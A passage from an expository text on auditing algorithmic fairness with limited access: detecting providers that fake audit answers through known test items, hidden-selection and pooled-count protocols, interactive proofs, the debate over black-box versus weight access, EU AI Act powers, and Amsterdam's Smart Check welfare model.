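The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how many different gaps the new kind of model can produce. With two people from group a and one from group b, a flexible model can approve any of eight combinations, but these produce only five gaps: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Approving nobody and approving everybody both give a gap of zero, and if the model approves only one person from group a, it doesn't matter which. Ajarra and Basu define a measure of flexibility, the SP dimension, that ignores such duplicates. For the easier task, the required sample grows roughly in proportion to this dimension divided by ε². The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so auditing the gap takes no more information, in this sense, than learning the whole model. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither task is possible.

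They tested the method on a simple model trained on the COMPAS data, with a random forest and a neural network as the planned replacements. With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 percentage points. On a dataset of student performance, it was off by 0.8 points.

The method requires the provider to disclose its plans and keep to them. It also covers only one criterion and one population. An approved update could preserve the selection gap while changing the error rates. The selection gap could also change without any update if an advertising campaign brought in different applicants.

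### Test items with known answers

An auditor can test whether the answers are genuine by including cases whose correct answers they already know. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analyse a version in which the auditor holds a private set of cases with true outcomes. If the answers disagree with these outcomes more often than a good model's would, the auditor has reason to suspect they are not the model's real answers.

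How well this check works depends on the base rates and on how predictable the outcome is. Suppose the auditor has outcomes for 1,000 people in each group, with base rates of 60% and 40%. Any set of decisions with equal selection rates must disagree with at least 200 of the 2,000 outcomes, or 10%. An error rate of 10% stands out if good models for the task are wrong about 3% of people, but not if they are wrong about 20%. If the base rates are equal, decisions can match every outcome and still have equal selection rates, so the check can't distinguish genuine parity from a false appearance of it.

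The same arithmetic could count against an honest provider. If a lender really selects both groups equally on a very predictable task, its error rate will look suspicious. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an honest model always stays below the auditor's threshold.

They simulated audits with up to 5,000 known items. In predicting whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph, the largest gap that could escape detection shrank towards zero as the number of items grew. For another attribute of the photographs, and for predicting whether people in Minnesota had jobs, some of the gap could still go undetected with 5,000 items. They also proved that the check gives no protection if the provider knows the auditor's standard for plausible answers, so an auditor should not base that standard on a public dataset.

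Known outcomes are hard to get for loans, but the known answer doesn't have to be a true outcome. Godinot and colleagues suggest that an auditor could first collect some of the model's answers through its public interface and then include the same profiles in the official audit. A mismatch shows that the two sets of answers differ, and the auditor needs no repayment records to find it. If the provider altered a share s of its audit answers, and q is the chance that it cannot recognise a known item, then with k known items

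chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qs)^k

With 5% of answers altered and q = 0.8, 20 known items would reveal the problem 56% of the time and 50 items would reveal it 87% of the time. This assumes that the provider did not update the model between the two rounds of queries. If it did, a mismatch may have an innocent explanation.

### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues combine known items with a protocol that conceals from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider and auditor agree on a large set of candidate profiles. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then looks up a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones. Their version also lets the auditor check that the provider hasn't changed the database since committing to it.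 A lookup in a one-gibibyte database took about 0.12 seconds.

They calculated how often an auditor with 50 known items would catch a provider that concealed half of its selection gap:

| Data | Groups compared by | True gap | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS | gender | 14.8 points | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults | gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
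| Online hate speech | language | 0.8 points | 2% | 3% |

Detection is weak in the last row because hiding half of a very small gap requires altering few answers, and because the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data.

The improvements depend on Godinot and colleagues' assumption that the provider alters enough answers to be fairly sure of passing whichever subset the auditor draws. For race in the COMPAS data, this caution raises the share of altered answers from 2.8% to 5.6%. A provider that accepted a greater risk of failing would alter fewer answers, and the advantage over an ordinary audit would shrink. A larger candidate set does not solve this, because the chance of detection depends on the share of altered answers rather than their number.

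The protocol also works only if the provider takes part, so it suits a regulator better than a nonprofit. The candidate profiles must represent the people who use the system. If they don't, auditors may learn little about real applicants even if the answers are genuine.

### Pooling the counts of several organisations

Hospitals, employers and civil-society groups often hold real cases that they could submit to a model, but each has too few or sees only part of the population. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such organisations audit a language model together. The organisations would exchange only counts of how many people in each group they queried the model about and how many of them received a positive decision, so they wouldn't have to share sensitive records.

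Organisations that combine their audits need to add up the counts instead of averaging their separate results. Suppose one organisation queries 900 people from group a and 100 from group b, and the model approves 810 and 80 of them. Another queries 100 people from group a and 900 from group b, and the model approves 20 and 90. Each organisation finds a gap of 10 percentage points. But their combined counts are 830 approvals among 1,000 people in group a and 170 among 1,000 in group b, a gap of 66 points.

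A participant that reports false counts could distort the total, so the protocol runs in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each, and gives less weight to participants whose new counts are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. It doesn't compare participants with one another, because an honest hospital with unusual patients would then look suspicious. In an experiment on biographies where 23% of participants were dishonest, the estimated gap was off by 2 to 5 points, while standard methods that discount outliers were off by as much as 26 points. Even with 49% dishonest participants, the protocol never passed a moderately or very unfair model as fair. It was less reliable for models close to the tolerance, where a small error changes the verdict.

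Biswas and colleagues assume that someone approves the participants in advance, that dishonest participants do not collude, and that the pooled cases represent the population. They also assume that the provider answers the queries as it would answer anyone else's. This is more plausible for real cases from many organisations than for invented profiles from one auditor, but the protocol doesn't test it. Using decisions that ordinary customers had already received would remove this doubt, because the deployed model made them, but customers who volunteer their decisions may not be typical.

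### Proofs that the provider supplies

In an interactive proof, the provider supplies evidence for a claim about its model and the auditor checks a small part of that evidence. Suppose a provider returns answers for 10,000 people, 60% of them approvals, but its model would approve only 55% of these people. At least 500 of the answers must then be false. If the auditor checks 60 answers at random against the model, it has about a 95% chance of finding a false one.

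Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) prove in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* how much work this can save the auditor. To verify a rate to within g, the provider evaluates on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor only about 1/g. For a precision of one percentage point, that is 10,000 cases for the provider and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constants. The saving is largest when each evaluation takes a lot of work, for instance because a person has to judge the output. The method covers most of the group criteria. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each require four verified rates, error-rate balance requires eight, and calibration at a single score requires two.

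The auditor still has to find about 1/g² real people to use as test cases, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the provider can reduce this number in general. Artificial cases avoid this problem. The parties can agree on a program that generates them and let a later lottery draw determine which ones it produces, so that nobody can choose convenient cases. Many auditors can then reuse the provider's work.

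But the result then applies to an artificial population. Couteau and colleagues calculate how much this could matter. If the artificial and real populations differ by τ, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, a rate for the whole population is off by at most τ. For a group that makes up a share β of the artificial population, the rate can be off by as much as

2τ/(β − τ)

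If the difference is 2% and the group makes up 10% of the population, this limit is 50 percentage points. A proof that selection rates are equal for artificial applicants could therefore be almost useless for a small group, even if the artificial population looked very realistic overall.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues cite versions that prove a model was trained under a fairness constraint, or that it was fair on the data it received in use. These proofs need the provider's cooperation and can require a lot of computation. Couteau and colleagues add that a correct computation can still mislead if the provider chose the data or the metric to suit itself.

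The proof applies only to the exact model, case generator and scoring rule used in the audit, so a change to any of them requires a new proof. The proof can support a claim about error rates only if the labels are reliable. None of these safeguards can replace missing outcomes, because a lender's answers can all be genuine without showing who would have repaid.

### What each kind of access makes testable

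An auditor who needs more than genuine answers has to obtain other information. The table shows what each kind adds to query access.

| Further access | What the auditor can now test | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The score distributions at every cut-off, and calibration if outcomes are available | Who applies, and who would repay |
| Applicant records with group labels | Demographic parity among real applicants, including subgroups | Outcomes, and people who never applied |
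| Outcome records | Predictive parity and, with outcomes or base rates for everyone, error rates | Outcomes for refused applicants, and errors in the records |
| Training data | Whether the data omit some groups or contain biased labels | How the finished model behaves |
| Weights | How the model responds to every possible input | The population, its outcomes and the causes of its differences |
| Staff who know the data | What each variable means and how the organisation collected it | Independent confirmation of what staff say |

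Cen and Alur explain that training data alone cannot establish how a model behaves, because developers can train many models on the same data, and these may differ in accuracy and fairness. The training procedure alone cannot establish this either, but it can reveal questionable design choices. For example, around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. Its data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the formula might have made the company justify or abandon this weighting.

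The weights are the most closely guarded part of many models, but they are of limited use in a fairness audit. They specify the model completely, so they can replace an unlimited number of queries, but they contain no information about which real applicants would repay. The three sets of repayment outcomes that fitted the lender's decisions in an earlier table would fit its model's weights equally well.

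The weights don't supply a causal graph either. In the earlier tax example, they would reveal the income cut-off but not whether nationality affects income.

The weights do help with claims about every possible input. No finite number of queries can prove that a model never reacts to the sex field, but an auditor can confirm this for a simple formula by checking that the field's weight is zero. Confirming individual fairness required a limit on how quickly the score could change between tested incomes, and for a simple model the weights provide that limit. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse. The weights may also leave out the rules and filters around the model, so an auditor needs access to those too to verify the deployed system.

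Staff can explain what the variables mean, which may not be clear from the data. They may also know why some outcomes are missing, for example because a loan officer used to approve certain applicants by hand. The auditor should check these explanations against documents where possible, because staff may be mistaken or have an interest in the result.

### The dispute over access

Researchers disagree about how much of this access an audit requires. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor cannot test every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thought of. A model can pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased. Queries also reveal little about which part of a system caused a problem, so it is harder to fix. They recommend giving auditors the model's weights and contextual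 information such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

They add that without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can never guarantee anything about a black-box system. This is right for claims about every input, but too strong for claims about averages. A random sample of applicants estimates the selection rate with a known margin of error, however complicated the model is.

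Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum that every auditor should have, and call it the most flexible and least ambiguous form. Evidence from queries concerns the model under audit, whereas evidence from training data could apply to many models. The same test also works on different kinds of model, costs relatively little and protects trade secrets. They accept that black-box access is not enough for every purpose, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about the starting point. Cen and Alur would begin with queries and add whatever a particular test requires, while Casper and colleagues want broader access when an audit calls for a high level of scrutiny.

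Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, defends the method more strongly in the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply to Casper and colleagues. O'Neil argues that auditors should decide whether something is going wrong and engineers should explain and repair it, and that an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest. O'Neil also sees no need to study a model's reasoning if it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

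This reply is strongest on data. O'Neil's audits use all the historical records available, so they measure how a system treated real people instead of relying on invented inputs. But companies provide those records, or regulators compel them to. O'Neil's "black box" therefore includes the applicant records, and perhaps the outcomes, that an outsider with only query access lacks. The post makes a good case that auditors don't need the model's weights, but it doesn't show that query access alone is enough.

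Records show little about kinds of people who rarely apply, but an auditor can query the model about them. To check the group criteria, an auditor who already has query access would usually gain more from applicant and outcome records than from the model's weights. The weights matter more for checking a claim about every possible applicant.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that wider access could leak trade secrets. They suggest that auditors could run their tests through a restricted interface or at the developer's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They also note that companies have an interest in the outcome of this debate. In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than access to its source code. Casper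 and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### What European authorities can demand

The final AI Act gives public authorities more than query access. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. The national authorities that enforce the Act can demand full access to these systems' documentation and to their training, validation and testing data. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request the documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for a technical test of the system.

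A nonprofit or journalist gets no such right of access, although anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authority. The Act also requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market and, as Cen and Alur note, again after a substantial modification. A smaller update can still change a selection gap without triggering a new assessment. Biswas and colleagues caution that what providers disclose under such laws is self-reported and may be incomplete. The training and testing data may include past outcomes, but a lender's data will usually lack them for applicants it refused.

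Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, most rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Anyone planning an audit under the Act will need to check which date applies to the system.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud is a rare public case in which outsiders got much more than query access. The model, Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 data points and learned from historical data. The Pulitzer Center reports that a team of fraud investigators and data scientists spent years on it.

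Early tests revealed bias, and the city revised the model. The model's entry in the register, written before the pilot ended, was optimistic. It said the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, such as age, country of birth and nationality, and was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation.

The city then tried the model on live applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city eventually abandoned the system. In response to a public records request, the city gave journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants.

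The early claim and the pilot results may be consistent. A model can treat groups unequally, but less so than staff do. New applicants may also differ from those in the historical data, and if the city had investigated only some past applications, its records would not show how many of the others involved fraud. Inspecting the weights or running more queries would not have revealed such problems in advance. The city found the remaining bias by running a pilot and examining the results.

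Lighthouse Reports writes that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency confirmed it had never audited its model for bias.
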